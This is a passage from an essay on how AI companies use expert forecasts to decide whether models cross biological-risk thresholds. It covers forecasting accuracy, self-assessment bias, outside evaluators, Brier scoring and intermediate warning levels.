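Researchers have begun to apply formal methods to AI risks. Murray and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to estimate probabilities in a risk scenario. They found the approach promising but in need of improvement. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records.

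The median expert in that survey put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% for a scenario in which AI models match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. Testers can measure what a model can do but not how much harm would follow, and this form of question keeps the two separate.

Neither Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 nor OpenAI's August statement on Astra describes such a procedure. Both companies consulted experts, but the public can't tell whether the experts gave separate estimates or how accurate their past estimates were.

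### How accurate experts have been

The median expert in the same survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Later tests indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, at about the time of the survey.

Forecasters have made similar errors elsewhere. In a forecasting tournament the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

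Experts have also overestimated AI. Before METR's trial with software developers, specialists in economics and machine learning predicted that AI tools would cut the time for each task by almost 40%, but the tools slowed the developers down. Unlike the other cases, which involved predictions of what AI systems could score on a test, this one involved predictions of how much the tools would help people in practice.

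Experts have underestimated benchmark scores, but that alone is not enough reason to raise every expert's estimate for weapons thresholds, which depend on practical help. Anthropic similarly gives less weight to strong test results because real-world performance usually lags behind them. But METR's trial, in which the developers worked on software they knew well, is weak evidence of how much a 2026 model would help a team without a specialist, which is the situation CB-2 describes.

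### Reducing bias in the judgement

A company that judges its own model has a stake in the answer, and it chooses the experts, decides what they test and interprets the results. Outside experts can help only as much as the evidence they see allows. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that most of Anthropic's case rested on the model's failures in red-teaming exercises. Readers can't repeat those exercises or inspect the transcripts, many of which would be dangerous to publish.

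The obvious remedy is to give outsiders private access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Frontier Design and METR tested that model before release. Frontier Design had also been involved in the crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5, which produced the strongest evidence for CB-2. An evaluator that a company picks can therefore still give it unwelcome results, but the company decides what those results mean. A government institute that chose the panel itself, read the full transcripts and published its own conclusion would be a stronger check.

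Experts may also anchor on what they have seen a model do with a small budget. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing the experts how performance changed with budget and asking for separate estimates at, say, $100, $10,000 and $1 million. If the estimates hardly differ, the experts should be able to explain why more spending wouldn't help.

Lack of feedback is harder to fix. An expert who wrongly puts a model below CB-2 may never learn of the mistake, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Recorded probabilities would help with questions that do get an answer, such as whether generalists will beat specialists in the next exercise. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the generalists win, an expert who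 said 10% scores 0.81 and one who said 60% scores 0.16. After a few dozen questions, the scores would begin to show whose judgement deserves more weight.

Companies could also treat every uncertain case as having crossed the threshold. This protects against overconfident experts, but filters that block dangerous biology also block some useful research, and if every new model gets the same label, people can no longer use it to identify the most dangerous ones.

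*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding several lower warning levels as a compromise. With a single threshold, any missing ability is a reason to say that the model hasn't crossed it. Under the proposal, partial evidence would be enough to require stronger safeguards, and the company would have to justify not applying them. It would also have to commit to the triggers before seeing the results, which leaves less room for wishful thinking.

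For example, a company could promise to tighten its security if generalists using a model did as well as specialists. Mythos 5 would have met that condition in the crop-disease exercise, even though Anthropic placed it below CB-2. Still, warning levels only work if the company sets them low enough and doesn't change them, and Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold within months of adopting it.
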